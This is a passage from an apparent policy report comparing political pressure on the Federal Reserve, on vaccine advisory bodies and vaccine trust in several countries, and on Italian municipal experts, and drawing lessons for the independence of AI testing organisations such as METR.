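Trump went further against the Fed in his second term than he had with his tweets, threatening in spring 2025 to fire its chairman, Jerome Powell. Financial markets reacted badly, then calmed somewhat after he said he wouldn't, according to WBHM's *A weird partisan pattern of trust in the Fed*.

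In August 2025, President Trump tried to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. No president had removed a Fed official since Congress created the central bank in 1913, according to Reuters' *Supreme Court rejects Trump’s bid to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook* (2026). In January 2026, Fed chair Jerome Powell disclosed that the Justice Department had served the Fed with grand jury subpoenas over his testimony to Congress about a building renovation. He said the real reason was the Fed's refusal to set interest rates as the president wished.

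The accusations against Cook and Powell had nothing to do with their competence as economists. The attacks on METR were similar in this respect. An accusation about someone's private conduct or honesty is easier for the public to follow than a dispute about interest rates, and it gives a government legal grounds to dismiss that person.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court let Cook keep her job while she fought the dismissal. The same day's rulings allowed presidents to fire the heads of other independent agencies at will, with the Fed as the exception (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*). The majority found that Trump had denied Cook protections she was entitled to (ABC News, 2026, *Supreme Court blocks Trump, for now, from firing Fed Board member*). The vote was 5–4 (The New York Sun, *Supreme Court Allows Lisa Cook To Remain at Fed*), so one switched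 vote could have changed the outcome. The ruling left the underlying case open.

Trump got a new Fed chair when Powell's four-year term in the post ended in May 2026. He had nominated Kevin Warsh, who, like him, had argued for lower rates. Equitable Growth, a think tank critical of the president's policy, therefore sees the nomination as a possible attempt to gain influence over the Fed. A president is entitled to appoint people who agree with him, and a chair has only one vote on the committee that sets rates. But fixed terms only delay a determined president, because enough of them eventually expire.

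### Which protections worked, and which AI testers have

Cook kept her seat because a statute limited the president's power to remove her and the courts enforced it. The Fed also earns its own income, and its governors serve long terms that end at different times. A president therefore can't starve it of money or replace the whole board at once. AI testing bodies have few of these protections:

| | Federal Reserve | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute | METR |
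|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Executive decision | Executive decision | Private nonprofit |
| Who controls its leadership | The president appoints governors but needs cause to remove them | The administration | The government | Its own board |
| Income | Its own | Government budget | Government budget | Donations, plus free use of developers' models |
| Power over those it examines | Banks must obey its rules | None; developers volunteer | None; developers volunteer | None; developers can end its access |
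| Market prices that react to interference | Bonds, the dollar, interest-rate futures | None | None | None |

CAISI is the most exposed to political pressure. No court blocked the administration from removing Collin Burns as its director. METR is safer from the president because he can't dismiss its staff, but it depends on the companies it examines. State disclosure laws have the legal protection closest to the Fed's, since a governor can't repeal them alone and courts can enforce them.

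Market prices may be the hardest of these protections to copy. If investors think a government is about to take over its central bank, they can sell the government's bonds or the country's currency within minutes, which makes borrowing or imports more expensive. The government then faces consequences for interfering long before inflation rises. This may be why Trump backed away from firing Powell in 2025, though he could have had other reasons.

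Markets do not reliably protect central banks from political pressure. In the study by Bianchi and colleagues, the prices of long-term government bonds rose after Trump's tweets, and stock prices seem to have risen slightly too, because investors expected lower interest rates and welcomed them. In Turkey, the currency fell at once, but the president ignored it. Markets seem to restrain a leader only if investors fear inflation more than they like low interest rates, and if the leader cares what investors think.

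AI safety has no such price signal. When officials told CAISSI to stop publishing reports in June 2026, no price moved to show that the public had become less safe. AI companies' share prices would be a poor substitute, because less testing could save the companies money and raise those prices even as the danger grew.

The harm from weakening AI testing might also take years to appear, or appear all at once. When Nixon's pressure led to higher prices, people could see them in the shops. If a government weakens AI testing and nothing goes wrong for several years, its supporters can say the tests were never needed.

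## Whether distrust of one vaccine spreads to others

Studies of central banks show that political attacks can damage an expert body, but they reveal little about whether distrust spreads from one body to another, since a country normally has only one central bank. Vaccines allow a more direct test, because most countries give children several and record who received each one. When a scandal discredits one vaccine, researchers can check whether parents also start refusing vaccines the scandal did not involve.

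A scare like this is a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that affects some people but not others who are otherwise similar. Researchers can use the unaffected group to estimate what would have happened without the scare. This is the closest anyone has come to testing the trust channel, because deliberately frightening parents for a study would be unethical.

### Denmark: a shared appointment

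In January 2009 Denmark began offering girls a vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer. Newspapers reported alleged side effects in 2013, and a television documentary about sick girls followed in March 2015. The claims were unsubstantiated, but uptake fell from about 95% to just over 30%. A similar scare in Japan caused a large drop in HPV vaccination from a rate of 70%, according to UNC's *Correcting vaccine misinformation is a difficult process, Carolina study shows* (2020).

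Danish girls were due the HPV vaccine at 12, the age at which both sexes were due a second dose of the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Boys were not offered the HPV vaccine, so Gørtz, Brewer and colleagues (2020), in *The contagious nature of a vaccine scare*, used them as the comparison group. Their records cover 827,716 children and show how many had received the second MMR dose by age 13:

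| Year of birth | Girls | Boys | Girls' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1995, before the HPV vaccine | 86.4% | 85.1% | 1.3 points |
| 1996–2000, when HPV uptake was high | 87.5% | 82.9% | 4.6 points |
| 2001–2003, affected by the scare | 79.8% | 78.5% | 1.3 points |

Economists usually analyse such data with a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected group. Between the last two rows, girls' coverage fell by 7.7 points and boys' by 4.4, so the scare seems to have lowered girls' coverage by 3.3 points. HPV uptake fell by 16.5 points among the same girls, so for every five girls who missed the HPV vaccine because of the scare, roughly one missed her second MMR dose too.

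Some girls may have missed MMR because their parents stopped taking them to the doctor for the HPV vaccine, rather than because the parents distrusted MMR. Of the girls who received both vaccines, 91% got them in the same week, probably at the same visit, so the HPV vaccine had given parents an extra reason to go. The table fits this explanation well, because the girls' lead over the boys went back to exactly what it had been before the HPV vaccine existed. If the scare had turned girls' parents in particular against MMR, the girls should have fallen behind the boys.

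However, comparing girls with boys would miss any general suspicion of vaccines that led parents to refuse MMR for their sons too. Boys' coverage did fall, but it had been declining for years, and a change in the vaccination schedule may have led some families to forget the dose.

### Britain: a small spillover among educated parents

In February 1998 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a paper by the doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues describing 12 children with developmental disorders. The parents of eight blamed the MMR vaccine. Wakefield suggested giving the measles, mumps and rubella vaccines separately until research had ruled out a link with autism. Many later studies found no link, and by 2003 researchers broadly agreed that the MMR vaccine was safe.

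MMR uptake among two-year-olds in England fell from a peak of 92% in 1995–96 (Moss, 2005, *Take-up of MMR vaccine shows first rise in a decade*) to 80% in 2003–04. Uptake of the other routine vaccines was still around 93% that year (NHS Digital, *NHS Immunisation Statistics*). Speers and Lewis (2004) noted that many parents who rejected MMR still accepted other vaccines for their children.

Highly educated parents showed a smaller effect that is not visible in the national average. *Anatomy of a Health Scare* (Anderberg, Chevalier and Wadsworth, 2008) compared 95 health areas in England by the share of adults who had stayed in education until at least 19. Between 1998 and 2003, MMR uptake fell by about ten percentage points more among parents with this much education than among others. Their uptake of the uncontroversial vaccines also fell, by six or seven points more than other parents'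 uptake.

A missed appointment can't easily explain the spillover from MMR to other vaccines, because British babies get the others at two to four months and MMR at about 13 months. Educated people's uptake of cervical screening rose over the same period, so they weren't turning away from preventive medicine in general. Anderberg and colleagues suggest that the spillover came from a popular argument that too many vaccines could overload a child's immune system. Unlike the autism claim, which was only about MMR, that argument applied to every vaccine.

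The six or seven points are an estimate for a group that the study could not measure directly, because every area had a mix of parents. A separate survey of children born in 2000 and 2001 gives the estimate some support. By then, educated parents had lost their earlier lead of four or five points in uptake of the other vaccines.

The same survey shows that much of the distrust was specific to MMR. About 5% of the children had received a separate measles vaccine, which parents could get only from private clinics, typically for £80 to £100 per injection. Nearly half of the parents who rejected MMR still sought protection for their children by buying at least one of the three separate vaccines, almost always including the one against measles.

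### Pakistan: distrust of the vaccinators

In July 2011 *The Guardian* revealed that the CIA had run a sham vaccination drive in Abbottabad, Pakistan, to collect DNA from children in a compound where it thought Osama bin Laden was hiding. The Pakistani Taliban then stepped up their propaganda against vaccines, calling health workers spies and claiming that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims.

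Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, studied 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. They compared children born before and after the revelation, in districts that had given Islamist parties many votes in 2008 and districts that had given them few. They counted a vaccination only if an interviewer could verify it on the child's card.

For each standard deviation of extra support for Islamist parties, uptake fell by 5.8 percentage points for the first polio dose and by 5.4 points each for the measles vaccine and the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. Uptake was fairly low to begin with, so these were declines of 12% to 20%. In districts near the top of the range of Islamist support, uptake fell by 23% to 39% relative to districts near the bottom. The method measures only how much more uptake fell in the more Islamist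 districts, so it would miss any distrust that grew equally everywhere.

The CIA's drive used hepatitis B vaccine, which was not one of the three vaccines in the study. The fall in polio vaccination is weak evidence of spillover because the Taliban attacked that vaccine directly, but the measles result is stronger evidence. Parents also became less likely to take a sick child to a formally trained doctor, and more families used a traditional birth attendant.

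Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann checked whether vaccines had become harder to get. The number of polio drives followed a similar trend in more and less Islamist districts. The sample also leaves out the tribal areas with the worst violence, and it ends around the time militants began killing vaccinators. Uptake fell by about three points more for girls than for boys. That gap is hard to explain by supply, but it fits a rumour that the vaccine sterilised girls in particular.

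The revelation alone probably did not cause the decline. Mainstream newspapers and television covered it widely, yet uptake fell more where people got their news from religious leaders, relatives and other informal sources. The scandal was real, and it made an existing campaign's false claims more believable.

### The Philippines: confidence fell further than anyone has shown vaccination did

In November 2017 the drug company Sanofi announced that Dengvaxia, its dengue vaccine, could make the disease worse in people who had never had it before. This warning was real, unlike the claims about the MMR and HPV vaccines. The Philippines had already given Dengvaxia to many children.

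*Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare* (Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo, 2018) compared a 2018 survey of 1,500 people with results from 2015. The share who strongly agreed that vaccines are safe fell from 82% to 21%, and the share who strongly agreed that they are effective fell from 82% to 22% (Medical Xpress, 2018). The questions were about vaccines in general, so distrust had spread beyond the dengue vaccine. In January 2018, some parents in Zamboanga also refused a deworming programme, according to a timeline by Ong Lim (2021).

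These figures measure stated confidence and probably overstate the change in behaviour. Someone who moved from "strongly agree" to "agree" counts as part of the fall but might still vaccinate a child. Fortune reported that vaccination rates, which were already low, fell further and that measles and polio returned. Without a comparison group, no one can say how much of the fall in vaccination the scare caused. In Britain, by contrast, the share of mothers who thought MMR was safe or only slightly risky followed much the same path as MMR uptake.

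Politicians made the Philippine scare worse. Most countries responded to Sanofi's announcement by changing their guidance and labels. Larson told VOA that in the Philippines, the announcement was an opportunity for politicians to attack the previous government for buying the vaccine. Officials performed autopsies on vaccinated children who had died and sued former health officials. An expert panel reported in February 2018 that it had found no direct link between the deaths and the vaccine, but the scare had already spread.

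### When distrust spread and how long it lasted

The size of the spillover seems to depend on what people were told to distrust:

| Case | Target of the accusation | Effect on other vaccines | Who reacted most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | One vaccine | Small, and mostly explained by lost appointments | Daughters of highly educated mothers |
| Britain | One vaccine, then the number of vaccines | Small nationally, larger among educated parents | Highly educated parents |
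| Pakistan | The people giving vaccines | Large where Islamist parties were strong | Parents of girls; people who relied on informal news |
| Philippines | One vaccine, then the officials who bought it | Large fall in confidence; unclear effect on uptake | Not known |

Four cases can't establish a rule, but it is plausible that distrust spreads further when it is directed at the people giving vaccines than at one product. Parents who think one product is dangerous can still accept the rest, but if they think the nurse is a spy, they have a reason to refuse everything the nurse brings.

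The people most likely to lose trust differed between countries. In Britain and Denmark, they were the well educated, perhaps because they heard about the alleged risks sooner. British parents with more education cut their MMR uptake mostly in the first two years, when there was still little media coverage. In Pakistan, the people most likely to lose trust were those sympathetic to the group spreading the accusation.

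Trust in the accused vaccine sometimes fell very quickly, and it usually recovered more slowly. *Vaccine Compliance* estimates that nearly half of the Danish girls born in 2003 postponed their HPV vaccination after the documentary. England's MMR uptake took nine years to rise from its low of 79.9% to 92.3%, according to *Highest MMR vaccine coverage in 25 years* (2013), although researchers had settled the question of safety by the start of that period. Uptake has since fallen to 87.9%, according to *Vaccination coverage statistics for children aged up to 5 years, England* (2026), but uptake of most other childhood vaccines has fallen too, so the old scare is unlikely to be the main cause.

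HPV vaccine uptake recovered faster in Denmark. Hansen, Schmidtblaicher and Brewer (2020), in *Resilience of HPV Vaccine Uptake in Denmark*, followed 328,779 girls and found that uptake rose again during a national information campaign, within about four years of the documentary. The health authorities ran the campaign with the Danish Cancer Society and the country's medical association for about $1 million. They aimed it at hesitant parents rather than firm opponents and used personal stories from women with cervical cancer.

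In Pakistan the decline was smaller for children born after mid-2012, about a year after the revelation. Around that time vaccinators began working with local religious leaders and carrying religious rulings in favour of vaccines. Children born near the time of the revelation still had lower vaccination rates.

Both campaigns relied partly on people other than the experts under suspicion. That may be why uptake rose, but both campaigns were national, so there was no group without a campaign to compare against. Uptake might have risen anyway as people forgot the scare. Hansen and colleagues add that few vaccination programmes have a documented recovery, so these successes may not be typical.

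### From parents to legislators

The September 2026 attacks on METR resemble the Pakistani case more than the MMR scare, because critics mostly criticized METR's donors and friends, not the accuracy of its tests. The comparison of AI warnings to the Covid panic is closer to the British argument about overloaded immune systems, which applied to every vaccine.

A parent who distrusts a vaccine can refuse it immediately, but a voter who distrusts AI evaluators has nothing to refuse. AI safety rules bind a few companies, which can run tests without the public's cooperation. Public distrust can therefore weaken these rules only through politicians, and most people may not care enough to press for a budget cut or a repeal because they will never meet an AI evaluator. They also have less reason to defend AI evaluators than parents have to defend vaccine experts.

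In the United States, a rough comparison, the same MMR controversy reached the public, but coverage for routine childhood vaccines was the highest ever when *Could it happen here?* (2005) appeared. One likely reason is that American children needed proof of vaccination to start school and British children did not, which fits a difference that Anderberg and colleagues point out. A legal duty can therefore keep a safety measure working while some people distrust it. California's disclosure law may have similar protection, but voluntary testing agreements don't.

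The protection lasts only while the government supports the duty, and US officials have contested vaccine advice since 2025. Distrust also affects laws and individual choices differently. Each refusal lowers vaccine coverage slightly, but a law can stay fully in force while support for it declines, then be repealed in a single vote.

The Danish case looks more like the resource channel, which needs very little distrust. MMR uptake probably fell because the vaccine was given at the same appointment as the HPV vaccine, much as two evaluators might share an agreement with a developer. Substitution could limit such losses. Many British parents who rejected MMR bought separate vaccines, and a government that distrusted METR might likewise hire a consulting firm instead of giving up on testing.

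Three kinds of evidence would show whether the vaccine findings apply to AI. Researchers could survey the same people before and after an attack on one evaluator, and ask how much they trust evaluators the attack didn't mention. This would need a comparison group that had not seen the attack, which is hard to find when the attack spreads widely on social media. Researchers could also copy the design of the Pakistani study and check whether legislators from districts where trust fell furthest became more likely to vote against AI safety bills. They could also track whether developers and donors withdrew from evaluators that had not been attacked.

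Distrust could take years to visibly spread from one measure to others. In Britain, the spillover to other vaccines became consistently clear only in data for 2002, four years after Wakefield's paper, partly because the figures lagged nearly two years behind parents' decisions. AI evaluators kept their access and funding in the three months after the September attacks, but that is too soon to detect a spillover as slow as Britain's.

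## How US vaccine advice was contested and partly replaced after 2025

The vaccine scares in Europe and Asia mostly began outside the bodies that advised on vaccines. In the United States in 2025, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., attacked vaccine experts whom he had the power to dismiss. The case shows what can happen when many public programmes rely on one expert committee and a politician takes control of it. Other bodies tried to replace the committee, which nobody has yet had to do for an AI testing institute.

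### How much depended on one committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, since 1964. Its work groups review the evidence on a vaccine, the full committee debates it and votes in public, and the CDC's director then adopts, changes or rejects the committee's recommendation. The committee can't order anyone to do anything, but over several decades Congress and the states wrote its recommendations into their laws. The Justice Department's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026) and the court order attached to it describe many of these laws.

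| What depends on the committee | How |
|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends, at no cost to the patient |
| Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes | It must cover recommended vaccines |
| Vaccines for Children, which serves about half of US children | The government buys from a list that the committee sets |
| Veterans' health care | Benefits follow the committee's adult schedule |
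| Compensation for vaccine injuries | The no-fault scheme covers only types of vaccine that the CDC recommends for routine use in children or pregnant women |
| Pharmacists' powers | In many states, pharmacists need a prescription for vaccines the committee hasn't recommended |
| School entry rules | States decide, but some of their rules refer to the committee's schedule |

All seven protections depend on the committee, even though different officials run them. Engineers call a shared part like this a single point of failure, because losing it disables everything that relies on it. The arrangement did have advantages, since legislators didn't have to vote on every new vaccine and a child on Medicaid was entitled to the same vaccines as a child with private insurance.

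Congress gave the committee's votes legal force but left the choice of members to the health secretary. The main legal limit on that choice was the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory panels to have a fair balance of views. Before 2025, few people outside public health had reason to care about this arrangement.

### The dismissals and the new schedule

On May 27, 2025, Kennedy, who had campaigned against vaccines for years, told the CDC to stop recommending COVID vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. He did not consult the committee. On June 9 he dismissed all 17 of its members, and two days later he named the first replacements. By August his department had removed medical societies from the committee's work groups, calling them "special interest groups".

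Kennedy said he was restoring public trust in vaccines. He accused the committee's old members of having conflicts of interest and of approving every vaccine they reviewed. Trust in the CDC had indeed fallen since the pandemic, especially among Republicans. His critics answered that the committee had withdrawn support for vaccines when the evidence required it. In 1999, for example, it withdrew its recommendation for a rotavirus vaccine after reports linked the vaccine to a dangerous bowel obstruction. They also said the new members knew too little about vaccines. A federal judge later found that only six of the 15 members then serving seemed to have meaningful experience with them, according to AJMC (2026), a medical trade publication.

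On August 8 a gunman who blamed a COVID vaccine for his poor health fired on the CDC's headquarters and killed a police officer. Later that month the White House fired the agency's director, Susan Monarez, less than a month after she took office. She told senators that Kennedy had demanded she approve the committee's recommendations in advance, which he denied. Several senior officials resigned in protest. Two acting directors followed, and the agency did not have another confirmed director until the summer of 2026.

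The new committee changed federal advice in three contested votes:

- In June 2025 it voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a preservative.
- In September it stopped recommending COVID vaccines as routine and left the choice to patients and their doctors.
- In December it voted 8 to 3 to end the universal recommendation of a hepatitis B shot at birth. Parents would decide for themselves if the mother had tested negative.

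The biggest change bypassed even the new committee. On January 5, 2026, after President Trump asked for a comparison with other rich countries, the CDC's acting director cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11, citing talks with officials from Denmark, Germany and Japan. Comparing schedules with similar countries is reasonable, but Techdirt, a blog hostile to the change, reports a Danish official's objection that Denmark has free health care for everyone and a population that largely trusts its institutions. Those conditions, which the United States lacks, may be part of why Denmark can recommend fewer vaccines.

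### What the courts could and couldn't restore

The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional body for children's doctors, sued in July 2025 with other medical groups. On March 16, 2026, Judge Brian Murphy suspended the January schedule, the three votes and the appointments of 13 of the committee's 15 members. AzPHA, Arizona's public health association, pointed out that he ruled on how officials had made these decisions, not on whether the decisions were good science.

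His reasoning on the January schedule had three steps:

1. Courts can review an agency's decision only if it has legal consequences. The government argued that the schedule was mere advice. Murphy replied that it determined who got free vaccines and which doctors had legal protection. He quoted Kennedy, who had warned doctors that they would lose that protection if they followed the AAP's advice over the CDC's.
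2. Several laws give legal effect to recommendations from this particular committee. Those references would be pointless if the CDC's director could ignore it.
3. The director had ignored it, so he lacked the authority to change the schedule.

The laws that made the committee worth capturing also gave the judge grounds to step in, and without them he might have had little to enforce. At one hearing he asked whether a court could review a recommendation that people get a shot that gives them measles. The government's lawyer said it could not.

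Murphy suspended the appointments for a different reason: the new panel probably broke the law on balanced membership. The suspension left the committee without enough members to vote. As of October 6, the committee had not met since the ruling and had cancelled two meetings (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*).

The government appealed only the ruling on appointments, and its argument has some force. It said Murphy had judged each member's qualifications himself, without a clear legal standard, and that other judges could now do the same to advisory panels across the government. It also said he had suspended members he had not found unqualified. At the October hearing, the appeals court's chief judge, David Barron, said it was hard to tell what harm the suspension was meant to prevent. *Murphy's Law* (Turley, 2026), a law professor's attack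 on the ruling, adds that the Supreme Court had already rebuked Murphy twice over immigration cases.

The court order restored old recommendations, but a court can't write new ones. The freeze kept Kennedy's supporters from withdrawing recommendations, but it also prevented anyone else from adding them. *CDC vaccine recommendations are at a standstill* (Stobbe, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the CDC still had no advice on mFlusiva, a newly approved flu vaccine that had done well in tests on older adults. Doctors could prescribe it, but insurers didn't have to pay for it.

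The administration still acted in other ways. Executive Order 14407, published on June 3, told the CDC and the committee to update the childhood schedule and told every federal agency to follow the updated version. On September 23, the health department rewrote its guidance for doctors on COVID vaccines. In October it proposed paying doctors to report suspected vaccine injuries, according to *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial*, an update from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Better reporting could help researchers find real side effects, but it could also produce many unproven reports for opponents of vaccines to quote.

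### Who took over the committee's work

The first substitutes appeared within about three months of the dismissals.

The AAP published its own schedule on August 19, 2025, ten weeks after Kennedy dismissed the committee. It could move this fast because it had published vaccine advice since the 1930s and had a standing committee of specialists. Kennedy called the schedule "corporate-friendly". The 2026 edition recommends routine vaccination against 18 diseases. According to YubaNet, more than 12 national medical societies representing over a million clinicians have endorsed it.

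On September 3, California, Oregon and Washington announced a joint body to issue vaccine advice, and Hawaii joined soon after. A group of northeastern states followed later that month. Fifteen governors, all Democrats, formed the Governors Public Health Alliance in October. The alliance has since filed a brief in the appeal over Kennedy's appointments, according to Georgetown Law's *American Academy of Pediatrics et al. v. Kennedy et al*.

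State laws went further than these alliances because they could require insurers to pay for vaccines. In September 2025 California replaced references in its laws to the committee's current advice with the committee's list as of January 1, 2025, and let the state health department update it. State-regulated insurers must cover the vaccines on that list, and pharmacists can give them. Massachusetts also told insurers to cover vaccines that its own health department recommends. The need was urgent because some pharmacies that autumn were asking for prescriptions or holding back COVID vaccines while they waited for the federal committee. By the summer of 2026 legislators across the country had introduced more than 400 vaccine bills and passed nine, according to CIDRAP's *Over 400 state vaccine bills, 9 new laws, 2 fed charters*. Some states were moving the opposite way. Florida's government,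 for example, had said it wanted to end all school vaccine requirements.

The insurers' trade association, AHIP, promised that its members would keep covering every vaccine that was on the federal list on September 1, 2025. Particle.news' *Court Freeze of U.S. Vaccine Panel Puts New Shots, Coverage in Limbo*, a news summary, says the promise runs to the end of 2026. Insurers had a financial reason to make it, since most vaccines cost less than treating the diseases they prevent.

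| Substitute | First appeared | Whom it helps | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical societies' schedules | August 2025 | Any doctor or parent who wants to follow them | They can't make anyone pay |
| Alliances of states | September 2025 | Residents of member states, nearly all with Democratic governors | They mostly give advice |
| State laws | September 2025 in California | People with state-regulated insurance; pharmacy customers | They can't bind federal programmes or employers that pay claims themselves |
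| Insurers' promise | September 2025 | Members of participating plans | It is voluntary, has an end date and may not cover new vaccines |

State insurance rules leave a large gap because federal law exempts employers' self-funded health plans from them. These plans cover more than half of American workers with insurance through their jobs.

The Vaccines for Children program is even harder to replace. By law, it can buy only vaccines on the committee's list, and no state or medical society can add to that list. A state could buy a new vaccine with its own money, but poorer states would struggle to. The substitutes therefore do least for the children with the fewest alternatives, those from low-income families in states that don't want to act.

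### Trust in the CDC, exemptions and measles

KFF, a health research organisation, has asked Americans for years whether they trust the CDC for reliable vaccine information. About 63% did in September 2023, about half in the autumn of 2025, and 47% in January 2026. Trust among Democrats fell from almost nine in ten in 2023 to a little over half in January 2026, while among Republicans it was around four in ten at both dates.

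These figures suggest that Kennedy's changes failed to restore trust, if that was their purpose. The changes did not win over many Republicans, and the CDC lost a large share of the people who had trusted it. But the changes may not explain the whole fall, because part of it came before the dismissals in June 2025. The surveys also can't separate the effect of the committee's troubles from that of Monarez's firing or general dislike of the administration.

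The Democrats who stopped trusting the CDC may still have trusted other vaccine experts. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people whose advice they would accept if the CDC and the big medical societies disagreed, more chose the societies. People apparently moved their trust to other experts, whereas several AI safety measures would fail together if distrust of one group of experts spread to others.

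Republicans' trust in the CDC fell during the pandemic, which probably made it easier for a president to appoint a critic of vaccines as health secretary. That secretary then used his legal powers to remove the experts, and Democrats' trust fell afterwards. Distrust among Republicans may therefore have made political control easier, and that control may then have caused distrust among Democrats. This sequence doesn't fit a simple version of either the trust channel or the control channel.

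It is too early to tell how these changes have affected vaccination. The share of kindergarten children with an exemption from school vaccine rules rose from about 2.5% in 2019–20 to 3.6% in 2024–25, while MMR coverage fell from about 95% to 92.5%. All of those children started school before Kennedy dismissed the committee, and the next year's class had already received most of its vaccines by then. Hepatitis B vaccination at birth was also falling well before the December vote.

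The same problem applies to measles. CIDRAP's *An executive order, a confirmed director, and 20 straight months of measles* appeared in August 2026, so those 20 months began around January 2025, before Kennedy took office. New York's declaration of a measles emergency in October 2026 confirms the danger but doesn't establish who caused it. A better test would compare children born after January 2026 in states that do and don't follow the AAP's advice, allowing for the gap that already existed between the two groups.

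### Two rival authorities

The substitutes preserved access to vaccines for many people but did not restore agreement. For ten weeks in early 2026, the CDC and the AAP made different recommendations for the same children. Murphy's order formally narrowed the gap, but parents could hardly be expected to know whether Kennedy's changes still applied, because published accounts differed. The newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist, in *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*, told readers that all of the changes were gone, while YubaNet described the status of the federal schedule as unclear.

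Each side also has supporters who reject the other's authority. After the ruling, advocates attacked both the committee's recommendations and the judge's order, according to Medical Economics (2026). The states that built substitutes were mostly Democratic, so where parents get official advice increasingly depends on which party governs their state. If the appeals court reinstates Kennedy's appointees, the two schedules could differ again.

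The conflict has also made it harder to discuss real uncertainties. Stobbe reports less public discussion of whether there is good evidence for giving children fewer shots, a question that might interest people in both parties. An expert who raises it now risks helping one side. AI evaluators could face the same problem if admitting that a safety test is weak came to sound like support for scrapping it.

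### What AI evaluation could copy

California's fallback to an older list is probably the easiest idea to adopt for AI. A law that relies on a government testing centre could say which public standard applies if the centre closes or stops publishing. But an old standard would become outdated much faster in AI. A vaccine schedule from January 2025 is still mostly sound, whereas a hacking test from that month would be too easy for the models of late 2026. The law would also have to name someone who could update the standard, as California did with its health department.

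Another lesson is to have a substitute ready in advance. The AAP had decades of experience, its own income and members in every state. AI evaluators such as METR are tiny by comparison. They could publish a joint standard within ten weeks, but few people outside the field would recognise their names.

Independent AI evaluators also lack the access that doctors have. The AAP could write its schedule from published trials without permission from Kennedy or vaccine makers. Evaluators need permission from the developers, so if the US testing centre stopped work, developers could choose which of its replacements were able to keep working.

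The AAP could also sue, because doctors had lost money on unused doses and unpaid counselling and because laws defined the committee's role. It is much less clear who could sue if officials silenced the AI testing centre, which no statute requires anyone to consult. State laws on AI safety give courts more to enforce, but so far the three main ones come from states with Democratic governors. If evaluators had support only in those states, they might keep their work but come to look like one party's experts.

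## What populist governments do to regulators and scientific advisers

Kennedy's takeover of the vaccine committee may have had more to do with his own views on vaccines than with the kind of government he served. To find out whether populists treat experts differently from other politicians, researchers need to compare many populist and non-populist governments in places that are otherwise alike. Italy's towns come close to allowing that comparison.

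### Italian towns that populists narrowly won or lost

In *A Costly Commitment*, Bellodi, Morelli and Vannoni used records from more than 8,000 Italian municipalities between 1998 and 2020. Towns that elect populists may have had worse finances or weaker officials to begin with, so the study used a regression discontinuity design, comparing towns where a populist narrowly won with towns where one narrowly lost. These towns should be much alike before the election, so later differences between them probably come from the result. The study counted candidates as populist if their backers included a party that political scientists class as populist, such as the League or the Five Star Movement.

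Bellodi and colleagues expected populists to clash with experts for the following reasons:

1. Voters lose trust in politicians and no longer want to leave decisions to their judgment.
2. Populists offer simple promises that voters can easily check, such as building a border wall.
3. Once in office, they try to keep these promises whatever the circumstances, so they don't want experts to assess whether the plans will work.
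4. They replace experts who resist with people who will do as they are told.

The results mostly fit this account:

| Yearly outcome | Average | Effect of electing a populist |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals and departures of senior managers, as a share of all senior managers | 23% | Up 13 points |
| Senior managers with a university degree | 44% | Down 13.1 points |
| Public contracts that ran over cost | 9% | Up 5.3 points |
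| Debts repaid, relative to new debts | 1.03 | Down 0.05 |

These effects are large, but they apply to small groups of people. Only 15% of Italian municipalities have senior managers, and half of those have four or fewer. In a town with four, the extra turnover means about one more manager is replaced during a mayor's five-year term.

The mayors' legal powers seem to have determined who left. Mayors can end a senior manager's temporary contract and demote managers with permanent ones, but they have little say over ordinary staff, whose turnover did not rise. Bellodi and colleagues also cite Fred Paxton's comparison of two cities with populist mayors. The mayor of Padua, in Italy, had strong powers and pushed through restrictions on immigrants, while the mayor of Wels, in Austria, had weaker powers and achieved little.

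The evidence that populists forced managers out is weaker. Forced departures rose and voluntary ones hardly changed, but the largest increase was in departures for "other reasons", a category that covers more than a third of all recorded exits. When the researchers repeated their test at arbitrary margins of victory, where nothing should have changed, about a fifth of the results still showed a jump. A degree is a rough measure of expertise. Most of Italy's populist parties are on the right, so the researchers can't fully separate the effects of populism from those of right-wing politics, although no single right-wing party accounts for the results.

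Losing experts can't explain all the financial damage, because the damage was generally worse in small towns, which have few or no senior managers to replace. A mayor may do as much harm by ignoring advisers as by firing them.

### Tactics that recur

Research on national governments is less precise, because countries differ from one another more than Italian towns do. According to Bellodi and colleagues, Michael Bauer and Stefan Becker (2020) found purges of staff and senior officials under many populist governments. A study of US presidents by Kathleen Doherty, David Lewis and Stephen Limbocker found a quieter method, in which presidents keep career officials who don't share their political views but give those officials' responsibilities to someone else.

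Four tactics recur in these studies and in the American cases in this report: replacing the people in charge, cutting staff or money, changing a body's name or legal status, and giving its work to someone else. In 2026 the Trump administration replaced the head of the US AI testing centre, renamed the centre and gave an intelligence agency the leading role in testing.

Politicians who aren't populists use these tactics too. In 2021 President Biden's head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dismissed the members of two scientific panels, many of whom Trump's appointees had chosen. In January 2025 Trump's EPA dismissed everyone on the same two panels and said it was reversing the previous administration's politicization. The Italian study is valuable because it compares populists with other politicians who had the same powers.

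### The power to remove agency heads

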